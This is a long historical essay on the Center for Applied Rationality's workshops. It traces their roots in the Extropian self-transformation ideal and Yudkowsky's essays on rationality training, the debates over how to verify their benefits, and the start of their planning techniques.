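# From Extropian self-transformation to the Center for Applied Rationality: the workshops, their role in AI safety and the evidence

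## The people, organisations and workshops from 1988 to 2026

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit organisation from the San Francisco Bay Area that has taught thinking techniques at residential workshops since 2012. Its standard course, the mainline workshop, lasts about four and a half days and is open to people from any field. Several of the people who built CFAR believed that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, and the workshops became one of the ways newcomers entered work on that danger. The courses are based on the idea that people can use reason and experiment to make their own minds work better. The Extropians, a circle of futurists in California, already held this idea in the late 1980s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who subscribed to their mailing list, later wrote the essays that CFAR's instructors relied on most.

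### The Extropians and their mailing list

In 1988 Max More, a graduate student at the University of Southern California from Bristol, England, founded the magazine *Extropy* with a fellow student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. The word had appeared earlier in a Star Trek novel. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, extropy stood for longer lives, greater human powers, expansion into space and order that arises without a planner. More, until then Max O'Connor, chose his new surname to remind himself of his goal, "always to improve, never to be static", and included the same idea in the Extropian Principles, the group's statement of beliefs.

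This made the Extropians transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. A reporter for The Observer (1995) visited a crowded apartment in Culver City and found a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report*, More and Bell had set up the Extropy Institute in 1990 and opened its email list in 1991. By then the institute had also begun to hold conferences. The list lasted longest, and *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduces a searchable archive of about 256,000 messages spanning twenty years.

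Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced himself as a subscriber. *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996) is addressed to a technologist who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*. Yudkowsky explained that the Extropians had debated whether to contact the man, but nobody had, because the concept of "actually DOING something" was apparently foreign to them. He told the man to expect the Singularity, the point at which self-improving machines leave human intelligence behind, in about 2025.

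Four years later he was still on the list. In May 2000, his *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000) presented a long plan for building a self-improving AI, which he signed as a member of the Extropy Institute. On 27 July, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. When the institute won tax-exempt status, he told the Extropians in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) and included a link for donors. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

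### From blogs to camps, 2006 to 2011

In 2006 Yudkowsky began writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of human judgement that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, another Extropian. In his first post, "The Martial Art of Rationality", he argued that psychologists had learned a good deal in fifty years about how to improve judgement, and that people could practise those skills as a pianist practises the piano. In 2009 he and his readers moved to a new community site, LessWrong. His posts from those years, which readers call the Sequences, became the community's common reading.

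People could read about rationality, but for a while nobody offered training in it. The push to offer it came from a practical difficulty at the Singularity Institute. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, by Issa Rice and Vipul Naik, quotes the journalist Jennifer Kahn, who reported that Yudkowsky kept finding people struggled to think clearly about the risk from AI or dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, volunteered to find out how to overcome this difficulty.

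Two camps followed in Berkeley that summer, and the institute paid for both. Salamon (2011), in *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk*, invited LessWrong readers to spend a week there from 28 May. She planned eight three-hour sessions on rationality, with exercises in rough estimation and in applying probability theory to daily life. Another five would cover social effectiveness, including body language, fashion sense and trips to clothing stores, and three would cover existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its prospects. She received 112 applications for just over twenty places. She said openly that the institute was paying because it wanted more rational, effective people who could do or fund the research it thought necessary, or use their influence in other ways.

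*Rationality Boot Camp* (2011) announced the second camp, which would run six days a week for ten weeks and include meditation, drawing lessons and "Rejection Therapy", the practice of making requests that one knows people will refuse. It also promised controlled comparisons on the participants to find out which exercises worked. Commenters liked the idea but had doubts about the length. One advised the organisers to try a single week first, since complex systems that work tend to grow out of simple ones that work. Two years later, a commenter from inside the group wrote that it was the week-long camp's success that "largely gave us the courage to try building CFAR".

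### CFAR from its founding to 2026

Rice and Naik date CFAR's articles of incorporation to July 2011, when it was called the Feynman Foundation. Insiders called it "Rationality Org" until May 2012, and its registered name changed that July. CFAR dates its founding to 2012 and names four founders: Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael "Valentine" Smith and Andrew Critch.

Galef, the first president, had studied statistics at Columbia University and worked as a freelance journalist. She already co-hosted the podcast *Rationally Speaking* and later wrote a book on clear thinking, *The Scout Mindset*, according to the EA Forum's *Julia Galef* entry. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.) Salamon came from the Singularity Institute and was CFAR's executive director until the end of 2016,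 when she succeeded Galef as president. An old CFAR staff page lists Smith as senior instructor and Critch as curriculum developer. Yudkowsky taught alongside Salamon and Galef at the three trial camps of 2012, which Salamon advertised in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness*, but he was not a founder. His institute, MIRI, provided CFAR's original funding, according to Kahn's (2016) New York Times article *The Happiness Code*.

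Galef (2013) recalls in *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)* that Salamon thought they could run their first workshops in six weeks. Galef thought "No way", but deferred to her more experienced colleague. The first camps were chaotic, with participants asleep in a heap on the living-room floor, but she came to think that the staff had learned more from them than they would have from extra planning. "Try stuff fast" became a habit among the staff. Instructors tested a class on each other and on volunteers, kept it if it helped, and otherwise changed or dropped it.

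CFAR ran seven main workshops in 2013, nine in 2014, four in 2015 and eight in 2017, by Rice and Naik's count. Its other programmes included a summer camp for mathematically gifted school students (from 2012) and the AI Risk for Computer Scientists series, run with MIRI (from 2018). At the end of 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would make AI safety its focus.

The pandemic stopped the workshops in 2020, and the staff announced a sabbatical that June. Salamon speaks of about five years of hibernation, though CFAR held some workshops in 2022, including free ones in Prague. The regular course returned in November 2025 with what CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* calls its first mainline workshop since 2022. A second followed in Texas in January 2026. In June 2026 the staff advertised a third in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop September 30th to October 4th SF Bay*.

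### Epistemic and instrumental rationality

CFAR's subject has two halves, and the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry gives them their usual names, epistemic and instrumental rationality.

Epistemic rationality is skill at forming accurate beliefs. For example, a man might be sure that his drive to work takes twenty minutes because it once did. If he times it for two weeks, finds that it takes thirty-five, and changes his belief to match, he has become a little more rational in this sense.

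Instrumental rationality is skill at acting to reach one's goals, whatever they are. The same man may know how long the drive takes and still be late every morning. If he wants to be on time, notices that he loses ten minutes looking for his keys, and starts packing his bag the night before, he has become more instrumentally rational, even though he has learned hardly anything new about the drive.

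CFAR's case for teaching people both to form accurate beliefs and to achieve their goals is that the first helps with the second. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, a participant's account, reports the usual pitch that certain mental tools give people accurate beliefs, which they need to achieve their goals. But a course could improve one without the other. It could make people better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right, without changing their lives, or get them exercising and answering their email without making them any better at telling what is true.

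### What happens at a mainline workshop

The format has changed little. About twenty-five participants arrive on a Wednesday evening and leave on Sunday night or Monday morning. A dozen or so staff and volunteers join them, and almost everyone stays at the same venue, usually in shared rooms. *More details on CFAR's new workshops* describes roughly eight hours of teaching a day. According to CFAR's FAQ for applicants, breakfast starts at eight and the programme runs until nine or half past nine at night, and many people keep talking afterwards.

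Most teaching happens in small groups. A workshop of twenty-four typically splits into three groups of eight, and often into smaller ones, and many exercises are done in pairs. Participants bring their own problems, such as a job they may want to leave, a habit they cannot keep or a project that has stalled. They learn a technique in class and try it on their problem while a partner or an instructor asks questions. One early participant reported that the classes only explained the basic tools, and that most of the value came from working out with instructors and alumni how to apply them to his own situation.

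In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, Salamon (2025) gives a reason for making the workshops four and a half days long. She says people take about two days to get used to a house full of strangers, which leaves two and a half for unusually earnest conversation. She also thinks people allow themselves to think in a new way when others around them are doing it and seem well. That is a plausible account of why a retreat might work better than a book, but it makes the workshops harder to study, because a participant who goes home changed may have changed because of the techniques, the company, or just five days away from work.

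From 2012 to 2020, a workshop cost $3,900, including room and board, and some participants received scholarships. CFAR now charges between $1,900 and $4,900, depending on income. Salamon estimates that $3,900 in 2012 is worth about $5,500 today, so even the top rate is lower than the old fee after inflation. Dissatisfied participants can still ask for a refund.

CFAR continues to help participants after the workshop. In 2013 it provided six weeks of one-to-one follow-up sessions, and it now offers four free coaching calls with a staff member. Participants also take home a 200-page handbook and join the alumni network, which Galef advertised as a benefit in itself.

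Applicants first have an interview, usually ten to fifteen minutes long, to see whether the workshop suits them. CFAR gives the median age of participants as 25, with a tenth over 40, and includes students and people at a turning point in their careers among those who should consider coming. Scientists, software developers, entrepreneurs, nurses and teachers have all attended. Participants have chosen to spend several days, and often several thousand dollars, on examining how they think, so they can't be assumed to resemble the general public.

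### The scale, and what is in dispute

Salamon puts the total for 2012 to 2020 at "sixty-ish" events of several days each, with close to two thousand participants. Elsewhere in the same discussion she says about 1,800, and the home page of CFAR (2025) lists 1,317 workshop alumni "and counting". The home page figure is undated and doesn't define "alumni", so it may be old or may exclude some kinds of event. Salamon's higher number is consistent with the size of CFAR's workshops before the pause. According to an earlier version of its FAQ, most had around thirty-two people, and sixty workshops of that size would total 1,920.

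Many participants in CFAR's workshops went home pleased, but people disagreed from early on about how much that proved. Galef told applicants in 2013 that nobody had yet tested the material in rigorous long-term studies, though alumni tended to report that they had got a lot out of it. A reader replied that any weekend retreat can produce glowing testimonials, however worthless its methods, and asked how CFAR controlled for the self-help effect. Another suggested that CFAR sell some places cheaply to people who accepted that they might get either the real course or impressive-sounding platitudes, and then compare what everyone had achieved after six months or a year.

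That argument was only about benefit to the participants, but people have made other claims for and against the workshops. A workshop could fail to improve anyone's judgement and still introduce a gifted mathematician to MIRI, or it could help most participants and harm a few. Four questions therefore need separate answers. Where did the workshops come from, and how much do they owe to the Extropians? Did they improve participants' thinking or lives? Did they help AI safety? Did they harm anyone?

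## What the founding texts show about the line of descent

Yudkowsky joined the Extropians' mailing list as a teenager, and CFAR's instructors later relied on his essays. These links alone don't show that the workshops continued Extropian self-improvement, because people can drop old ideas when they move on, and two groups can arrive at similar ideas from the same books. The texts allow a closer comparison. Max More explained what Extropians should do to their own minds in several versions of the Extropian Principles, and Yudkowsky explained in March 2009 why he thought rationality needed schools.

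### Self-transformation in the Extropian Principles

More finished version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* in January 1996. He posted it to the mailing list that July because many newer subscribers might never have read it. Its five headings were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Under self-transformation, More (1996) asked Extropians to keep improving themselves morally, intellectually and physically through reason, personal responsibility and experiment.

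Much of Max More's advice concerned how people should treat their own opinions. He wanted Extropians to examine their beliefs, habits and strategies critically, take pride in learning from mistakes, and avoid both conformity and mindless rebellion. He also wanted them to experiment on themselves, which meant looking for research on better ways of reaching their goals, judging the risks of each experiment on their own, and blaming nobody else for the result. He objected fiercely to governments that tried to judge those risks for them.

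Max More listed the tools he had in mind, then dropped some and added others in each of two later versions of the document, *The Extropian Principles*, version 3.0 (More, 1998), and *Principles of Extropy*, version 3.11 (More, 2003).

| Means of self-improvement | 1996 | 1998 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that act on the brain | yes | yes | yes |
| Computers and networks | yes | yes | yes |
| Accelerated learning | yes | yes | yes |
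| Applied cognitive psychology | yes | yes | yes |
| General Semantics and fuzzy logic | yes | no | no |
| Links between brain and computer | "soon" | no | no |
| Meditation and visualisation | yes | yes | no |
| Critical and creative thinking skills | no | yes | yes |
| Cognitive techniques and training | no | no | yes |

Alfred Korzybski devised General Semantics in the 1930s to train people to notice the difference between words and the things they stand for. Fuzzy logic allows for degrees of truth, and accelerated learning was a label for study methods said to give quicker results. Over seven years More's list shifted towards thinking skills that anyone could practise without equipment. "Cognitive techniques and training" would fairly describe what CFAR taught a decade later.

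For More, though, mental exercise was only the first stage. He expected people to start with their beliefs and habits and then rebuild their bodies and brains when technology allowed it. In 1996 he reserved "transhuman" for people who had consciously prepared themselves for that change, and "posthuman" for the self-programming and perhaps immortal beings they would become. He did not draw a sharp line between the two stages. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, an essay on the website of the organisation Humanity+, he says "technology" should include psychological methods as well as machines.

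His reading lists mixed science with self-help. In 1996 he recommended Stephen Covey's *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People*, Harry Browne's *How I Found Freedom in an Unfree World* and a guide to smart drugs. The ten titles he thought would best convey the Extropian outlook included *Prometheus Rising*, a book of mind-changing exercises by Robert Anton Wilson. In 1998 he added *Honoring the Self* by Nathaniel Branden, a psychologist who wrote about self-esteem. Neither list includes anything by the psychologists whose research on errors of judgement Yudkowsky later admired.

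By 1998 More was writing in greater detail about inner conflict. People carry a bundle of drives from evolution and culture, he wrote, and taking charge of oneself means choosing among "competing desires and subpersonalities" and having the discipline to stick to the choice. He thought that feelings and intuitions could carry useful information but that nobody should accept them without question, and that science could help people overcome their "cognitive and sensory biases". Similarly, instructors at CFAR workshops teach exercises for settling conflicts between parts of oneself and for consulting one's gut feelings.

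More was open to revising the principle of self-transformation. In an email of August 1996, he considered demoting it to part of a broader principle, "limitless improvement". A correspondent could see advantages in this but said he would hate to lose the idea entirely. The following month, More planned a new principle of self-ownership, which would include clarifying one's goals and having the self-discipline to achieve them. In the end he kept self-transformation as a heading and gave self-direction and rational thinking their own headings.

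Max More also wrote about the subject in "Technological self-transformation: Expanding personal extropy", a 1993 essay in the Extropians' magazine. Neural's *Extropy n.2*, an archive entry for the issue, lists it at page 15. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel quotes from the essay in *The Extropian Creed*. More had taken up Friedrich Nietzsche's idea of the Übermensch, a higher kind of human being who has overcome himself, but insisted that such a person would be benevolent, out of sheer health and self-confidence.

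In *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, More (2010) confirms that Nietzsche, along with many other thinkers, influenced the principle of self-transformation. He points to a line in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* in which life describes itself as "that which must always overcome itself". He also describes the Extropians' liking for critical rationalism, the view that people should hold every belief open to criticism. He opened a talk on the subject at the first Extropian conference in 1994 with Nietzsche's remark that courage means attacking one's own convictions rather than standing by them.

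### The Extropians' tools and the lack of a course

All this gave Extropians an ideal and a list of ways to pursue it, and some of them tried these. The Observer's reporter described a "lifestyle futurism" with its own T-shirts, handshake and greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), in which people began transforming themselves by taking an upbeat new name.

An exchange on the mailing list in November 1997 gives a better idea of how members handled a mental technique. Ramez Naam, writing from a Microsoft address, recommended neuro-linguistic programming (NLP), a collection of methods whose teachers promise to change people's habits and feelings through language and mental imagery. He had found it very effective after several months of trying it on himself, though he warned that this might have blurred his objectivity. In *Re: Totally logical?*, Anders Sandberg (1997) wrote that he had tried a little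 NLP too. He thought it was a large toolbox with no real theory behind it, which wouldn't matter as long as the tools worked. But it bothered him that its followers believed in it a bit too strongly and seemed to stick together in a way that was bad for critical thinking. He asked whether anyone from outside had tested it.

Before CFAR's 2013 announcement, Sandberg had found the difficulty with self-experiment, which is that the person judging the result wanted the experiment to work. Readers of the announcement had nearly the same worry about CFAR's workshops.

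The Extropy Institute did plan to collect such tools in one place. Its *Transhumanist FAQ*, from about 2003, has a chapter called "Tools for Transhumanists", with good short answers on falsifiable theories, double-blind trials and experimenter bias. It also has headings for the typical errors of human reasoning and for techniques that improve critical thinking. Both sections are empty in a surviving mirror copy, though the copy may have lost the text. Even if the answers once existed, a FAQ is not a course with teachers, classes and exercises.

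### Yudkowsky's case for a trainable craft

Yudkowsky (2009) asked for such a course in *A Sense That More Is Possible*, published on 13 March 2009, shortly after LessWrong opened. He responds to the common complaint that the few rational people someone has met didn't seem any happier. He replies that those people were probably not very rational. They might have been Objectivists (followers of the novelist Ayn Rand), ordinary scientists or ordinary atheists, and being any of these doesn't take much rationality. Even knowing how to derive Bayes's theorem, the basic rule for updating a probability on new evidence, doesn't make someone very rational.

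He thought a real discipline of thinking should make its students visibly more competent. But self-described rationalists mostly struck him as fairly bright people with one more hobby, and he blamed their training. They had improvised their skills alone, while even a new black belt in a martial art had gone through years of organised practice. He himself had worked hard on one skill, clearing up confused ideas, and he compared his grasp of the others to a casual street-fighter's grasp of kicking and blocking.

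Yudkowsky gave three reasons why there were martial arts schools but no "rationality dojos". Most people had never felt that rationality was something to practise as hard as chess, and rationalists were bad at working in groups. The third reason, which he called the chief obstacle, was the difficulty of testing, since it is much harder to tell whether you have taught someone to think than whether you have hit them.

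Psychologists had tested ways of reducing particular biases, but he thought their experiments were much too small, with perhaps an hour of practice and a test two weeks later. He wanted someone to put half the applicants through one version of a three-month summer programme and half through another, then survey them five years afterwards. Two years later his institute advertised a ten-week summer camp and promised controlled comparisons. The two plans are similar enough, and the people involved were closely enough connected, that the essay very probably influenced the camp.

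Two days after that essay, Yudkowsky published *Schools Proliferating Without Evidence* (2009), which describes what happens to a field that neglects testing. It draws on *House of Cards*, in which the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed more than three hundred studies of psychotherapists to find out whether their treatment worked, how well they understood people, and whether they got better with experience. Yudkowsky reports that patients who saw a therapist recovered faster than people who did nothing, but that the many rival schools of therapy did about equally well. He adds that therapists kept using the Rorschach inkblot test after hundreds of experiments had failed to support it, because it made such a good story.

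If every therapy helps about equally, a patient's gratitude is no evidence for his therapist's theory. He may have benefited from attention, from a sympathetic listener or from having decided to do something about his problem. Likewise, someone may come home from a rationality workshop much happier for reasons unrelated to the techniques it taught. One comment on *Schools Proliferating Without Evidence* asks which experimental evidence the LessWrong community could bind itself to in order to avoid the same fate. Another brings up NLP again, whose founders believed in testing while their students, according to the commenter, mostly didn't bother.

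### Reputational, experimental and organisational tests

In *Three Levels of Rationality Verification*, published the same day, Yudkowsky (2009) sorts the tests by what people can use them for.

A reputational test shows whether a teacher or a school can do something difficult in the real world. A martial arts master who fights realistic duels against other masters, and doesn't lose too often, is at least not a fraud. The equivalent for a teacher of rationality might be running a successful hedge fund. Such tests are good for a field, because schools that never compete have to rely on charisma and good stories, and their masters may begin to believe they have magical powers. But the tests can't show why someone succeeded. The fund manager may owe the fund's returns to intelligence, contacts or luck and have nothing useful to teach.

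In an experimental test, researchers randomly assign a hundred students to method A and a hundred to method B, then measure everyone the same way. The measure can be rough. Yudkowsky's example is happiness research, which relies heavily on asking people how good they feel on a scale of one to ten. The average of a hundred answers is useful even though each answer is unreliable.

Suppose method A raises scores by one point more than method B, and individual scores have a standard deviation of about two points for reasons unrelated to the course. You can then learn almost nothing about the methods from one student's score. With a hundred students in each group, most of the noise cancels out. The typical error in the difference between the two averages is √(2²/100 + 2²/100), or about 0.28 points, so a real difference of one point stands out.

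An organisational test has to work on individuals, even when they have a reason to cheat. Companies and universities need such tests to decide whom to hire or admit. Asking people how happy they are is good enough for research, but if a hedge fund hired only happy people, every applicant would rate themselves ten out of ten. Yudkowsky thought that people would learn to game any weak test once jobs or money depended on it. For example, high schools teach to the exam, and a fund manager can sell other investors insurance against a crash and report excellent profits every year until the crash comes. He also thought it obvious that the institution that teaches a skill should not certify it, since it has a motive not to fail anyone.

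The distinction matters for CFAR because people have wanted all of these things from its workshops. An applicant wants to know whether the course is better than another use of the money, which requires an experiment. An AI safety institute that hopes to find unusually good reasoners at a workshop needs a reliable way to judge individuals. Alumni enthusiasm can't show whether the course is the better use of money or which participants reason unusually well.

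Yudkowsky didn't claim to have the tests. He ended by asking readers for ideas, including stupid ones, and wanted them to think on their own before looking at anyone else's. In 2021, the LessWrong wiki entry *Rationality Verification*, edited by Yudkowsky, Ravid and others, still gave no solution and called verification possibly the largest single problem for anyone who wants to train people in rationality.

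### Alexander's doubt about practical gains

A few weeks later Scott Alexander, a LessWrong writer who went on to become a psychiatrist, questioned whether there was much of a craft to verify. In *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* (Alexander, 2009), he agreed that ordinary good sense is enormously valuable but doubted how much "extreme rationality", or x-rationality, adds to it. He defined x-rationality as the techniques and theories a person might learn from Overcoming Bias, LessWrong or a similar course of study, beyond what an intelligent, scientifically literate person already has.

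This is the right comparison for CFAR because most of its participants have been intelligent, educated people who already think fairly well. A workshop should be credited only with the improvement it adds, not with the whole benefit of being reasonable rather than foolish.

Yudkowsky had already conceded much of Alexander's factual point, since he too saw no crowd of rationalists at the top of every profession. He blamed the poor state of the training and inferred that a better art was possible, but Alexander's readers could just as well infer that there wasn't much more to gain. Neither inference is very secure. LessWrong was a few weeks old, the blog before it had existed for less than three years, and reading essays is not the same as training, so the lack of spectacular results in 2009 shows little about what a serious course could do. But anyone can defend an untested method by saying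 that nobody has tried it properly, and that excuse gets weaker with each attempt.

In the discussion that followed, people also answered that Alexander's category might be too narrow. If it included the doctors who developed evidence-based medicine, the deliberate study of judgement had at least one very large success. Dawes seemed a good example. He had fought to persuade clinicians that their experience was no better than simple statistical formulas, and his textbook on rational choice applied probability to everyday life. That achievement is real but mostly of a different kind, because doctors benefited from trials and formulas that replaced individual judgement, and most never had to become extraordinary reasoners themselves.

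Another concern was weakness of will, which LessWrong's members call by its Greek name, akrasia. A reader commenting on *A Sense That More Is Possible* suggested that this, not rationality, separated ordinary people from Yudkowsky's imagined masters. Even a stupid person can think of fifty ways to improve his life, such as giving up smoking or going on a diet, the reader wrote, and most of them would work if he did them. Meanwhile, many people with well-developed reasoning used it for nothing more interesting than winning debates. If that is right, a course on probability theory will disappoint its students however well they learn it, and the organisers should also spend time helping people carry out their plans. CFAR's workshops came to include both probability theory and help with carrying out plans.

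### Self-improvement and existential risk in 2011

The Singularity Institute's 2011 summer camps turned the call for training into classes and tied them to a cause. Salamon invited people to the one-week camp to "get on a path toward reducing existential risk and becoming more awesome". She acknowledged that a week was not enough for either, but thought it was long enough to make a start alongside others doing the same.

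The institute hoped to raise the odds that "an eventual Singularity" would be good by humane standards, and it was paying for the camp because it needed more capable people to help. The week could therefore serve the institute's purpose even if most sessions dealt with rationality and social skills.

That reasoning has a gap, because someone who becomes more effective may use the ability to build a software company or get a better job. The camp would reduce existential risk only if its participants already cared about the problem or came to care about it. One donor to the institute asked how the organisers expected graduates to help, and whether they had a long-term plan or were just trying things out. Another reader thought the announcement fitted two programmes. One would help clever people overcome inertia and start achieving things, while the other would direct the energy of people who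 already achieved a great deal to the most useful work. The first is what a self-improvement course does, the second is close to recruitment, and CFAR was still trying to combine them years later.

The one-week format was partly due to chance. The organisers held the one-week camp because the house they had rented for the ten-week camp came with a free extra week, and because readers had complained that ten weeks was too long. They also had some experience from the institute's earlier hosting of visiting fellows. The instructors were Salamon, Luke Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani, and they expected participants to have read at least twenty of the core posts in Yudkowsky's Sequences.

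Outsiders could find the combination odd. One would-be applicant asked how to describe the camp to his parents without making it sound like a cult, and someone suggested "summer camp". Some readers also worried about standards of evidence. When the organisers sought help with further training after the summer, one reader asked how they planned to avoid the fate of martial arts schools whose masters never face a real opponent, and hoped the answer wasn't simply that they were too smart to end up that way. The organisers replied that they wanted to develop measures of rationality, that some campers had worked on this over the summer, and that progress was slow.

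### Resemblance, transmission and rival ancestors

Jon Evans, a novelist and journalist, makes the strongest case for continuity in *Extropia's Children* (2022), a series of essays that traces the rationalists, the effective altruists and the alarm about AI back to the Extropians' mailing list. As a history of people, this is well supported. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson both went from the list to the blog they shared, and Yudkowsky sought donations for his institute among the Extropians. In its FAQ of about 2003, the Extropy Institute referred readers with questions about the Singularity to him and his institute. In the acknowledgements for the 1998 Principles, More thanks "Nicholas Bostrom", the philosopher who became a leading writer on existential risk.

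The concern with superhuman AI also carried over. In 1996 Max More wrote that "some of us" expected a Singularity, and in 2011 the Singularity Institute was paying for camps to help make the Singularity go well.

The later part of the line of descent, from Yudkowsky's essays to CFAR, is also well supported. The 2011 camp assigned his posts as preparation, and he taught at the trial camps of 2012. In *Creating a truly formidable Art*, someone formerly at CFAR describes a week when several former colleagues met to look back over the decade. Afterwards the writer felt an old ambition return, and remembered "the sense that more is possible" and the Beisutsukai, the masters of rational thought Yudkowsky had invented. So at least one insider connected CFAR's purpose with the 2009 essays by name.

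The record lacks a document that connects those essays with Extropian self-transformation. Yudkowsky could have read the Principles, since he introduced himself on the list in the year that More reposted them. But *A Sense That More Is Possible* and *Three Levels of Rationality Verification* mention neither More nor the Extropians. Yudkowsky names Dawes, Daniel Gilbert, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, all academic researchers on the mind, as people who had glimpsed the art he wants. His first example of a supposedly rational person who falls short is an Objectivist, whereas More had listed Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* among his ten essential books. Evans's history supports the claim that people and a concern about AI came from the Extropians, but shared membership is not enough to show that the workshops' method did too.

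Shared phrases don't settle whether the Extropians influenced Yudkowsky either. He defines rationality partly as attaining "the map that reflects the territory", an image Korzybski made famous, and Korzybski's system, General Semantics, was on More's list in 1996. But Korzybski's ideas had been circulating for decades in popular books and science fiction, so Yudkowsky could have met them in many places.

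Research on heuristics and biases is a much more likely source of what Yudkowsky wanted to teach. Psychologists in this field, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded in the 1970s, study the mental shortcuts people use and the predictable mistakes that follow. Dawes, who worked in the field, gave Yudkowsky a subject by trying to apply its findings to ordinary life, and a standard by holding psychotherapists to the experimental evidence. Max More wrote about cognitive biases in 1998, but for reading about thinking he recommended philosophers, sceptics such as Martin Gardner, and Douglas Hofstadter.

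The human potential movement may explain more about the form of the workshops than Extropianism does. It grew up in California in the 1960s around places such as the Esalen Institute, where people met for several days of intense conversation and exercises, believing that most people use only a little of their potential. CFAR's mainline workshops, with their shared rooms and unusually earnest talk among strangers, closely resemble those gatherings. The Extropian Principles do not, since More wrote about individuals who experiment on themselves, and his institute ran a magazine, an email list and conferences.

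CFAR's resemblance to Esalen, however, does not establish that the movement influenced it. The movement's influence on the Extropians is easier to document. Max More aimed at "self-actualization", a term that the psychologist Abraham Maslow had popularised, and recommended Timothy Leary and Wilson, two favourites of the California counterculture. The Extropy Institute's FAQ lists Maslow among the early writers who used the word "transhuman". The movement could therefore have influenced the workshops through the Extropians or through the Bay Area's many other self-improvement courses, or hardly at all. Yudkowsky's model for a school of rationality was the martial arts dojo.

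An older tradition lies behind all of these. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes Immanuel Kant's definition of enlightenment as leaving behind an immaturity that people have imposed on themselves by failing to use their own understanding. More and Yudkowsky would both have agreed with Kant, and each could have reached that view without the other. Most likely, Yudkowsky absorbed from the Extropians a general confidence that minds can be rebuilt, and got his particular ideas about how to train and test them from psychologists. The Extropian influence is a guess from his biography, while he stated his debt to the psychologists himself.

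### Where the workshops broke with the Extropians

Max More wanted Extropians to change themselves rather than other people. In 1998 he wrote that they should improve the world mainly by setting an example and communicating ideas, and he still held that view in 2003. He accepted that some members felt "intensely committed to the education and improvement of others", as long as they used voluntary means. CFAR's workshops meet that condition, since adults apply and can leave. But the purpose changed. For More, self-improvement was worthwhile in itself, and each person decided what to do with it. The Singularity Institute paid for people's improvement to advance a cause it had chosen before they applied.

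The Extropians were also more optimistic. Optimism was one of More's principles, and he told Extropians to dismiss gloom and defeatism. In 1996 he attacked environmentalists who issued "a stream of irresponsible doomsday predictions", and he included AI among the technologies that would transform life for the better. He favoured developing powerful technologies carefully, but not if that meant slowing progress. Salamon and her colleagues, by contrast, were recruiting people to prevent a catastrophe. The difference was partly a change of mind within the same circle. In 2000 Yudkowsky presented the Extropians with a plan to build a self-improving AI, and in 2011 his institute was looking for people who could help ensure that such an AI did no harm.

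CFAR also left out technological changes to the brain and body. More's programme ranged from meditation and better study habits to brain implants and new bodies, and he thought the first part made little sense without the rest.

More and Yudkowsky differed most sharply over what counts as an experiment. An Extropian who tried a drug or a mental exercise also judged whether it had worked, and More defended that arrangement as a matter of liberty. Yudkowsky wanted random assignment, standard measures and follow-up after five years, because he didn't trust people to judge their own improvement. CFAR took on both approaches. Its instructors tried things quickly and kept what seemed to help, much as an Extropian would have done, although its founders had read in an essay that this was not enough.

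## Techniques for making and carrying out plans

CFAR's instructors wrote down what they taught in a handbook for participants, most fully in the *Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021). Duncan Sabien, a former instructor, built it from worksheets that staff gave out at workshops. He warns against using it as a stand-alone guide. CFAR doesn't know what happens to people who only read it, and he guesses that reading it usually does little, since reading how to swing a racket hardly improves anyone's tennis. He later posted a lightly edited edition on LessWrong, *CFAR Handbook* (CFAR!Duncan, 2022). According to its introduction, the contents represent the rough state of the art in about 2017. Both editions are good evidence of what the instructors meant to teach, but weaker evidence of what participants learned.

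Sabien gives each class a label for how confident CFAR was in it.

| Confidence label | Basis | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Established and confirmed | Repeatedly confirmed findings with large, reliable effects | Trigger-action plans |
| Firm | Direct application of research | Inner simulator, including murphyjitsu |
| Mixed | Established research with speculative additions | Comfort zone exploration |
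| Anecdotally strong | Little or no research, but revised after participants' feedback | Goal factoring, resolve cycles, Hamming questions |

A fifth label, "preliminary/tentative", covers new and untested ideas. CFAR was rating its own classes, and the evidence for three of these six comes mainly from what participants told the staff.

An invented participant, Ruth, can show how the techniques fit together. She works in an office, wants to exercise three times a week, and has already joined and quit two gyms.

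### Fast intuition, slow reasoning and the inner simulator

The curriculum relies on a division between two kinds of thought that Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is fast, automatic and mostly wordless, and it runs all the time, producing feelings and reflexes. System 2 is slow, effortful and verbal, and working memory limits how much it can handle. Either can mislead. You may feel cold towards a new acquaintance because she looks like an old enemy, or ignore a justified unease because you can't put it into words. Sabien thinks people throw away useful information when they silence intuition and rely on explicit reasoning, which is what many take rationality to mean. Many of his exercises are ways of checking one kind of thought against the other.

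The inner simulator is CFAR's name for the intuitive expectation of what will happen next. People use it when they catch a falling pen, or see from the way a friend walks in that she is upset. Participants practise consulting it deliberately by picturing a scene and noticing their reaction. For example, they ask themselves what will happen to a laptop sitting on the edge of a table in a busy office, how surprised they would be if they bought food for twenty-five guests and seventy turned up, or which part of their email irritated a colleague.

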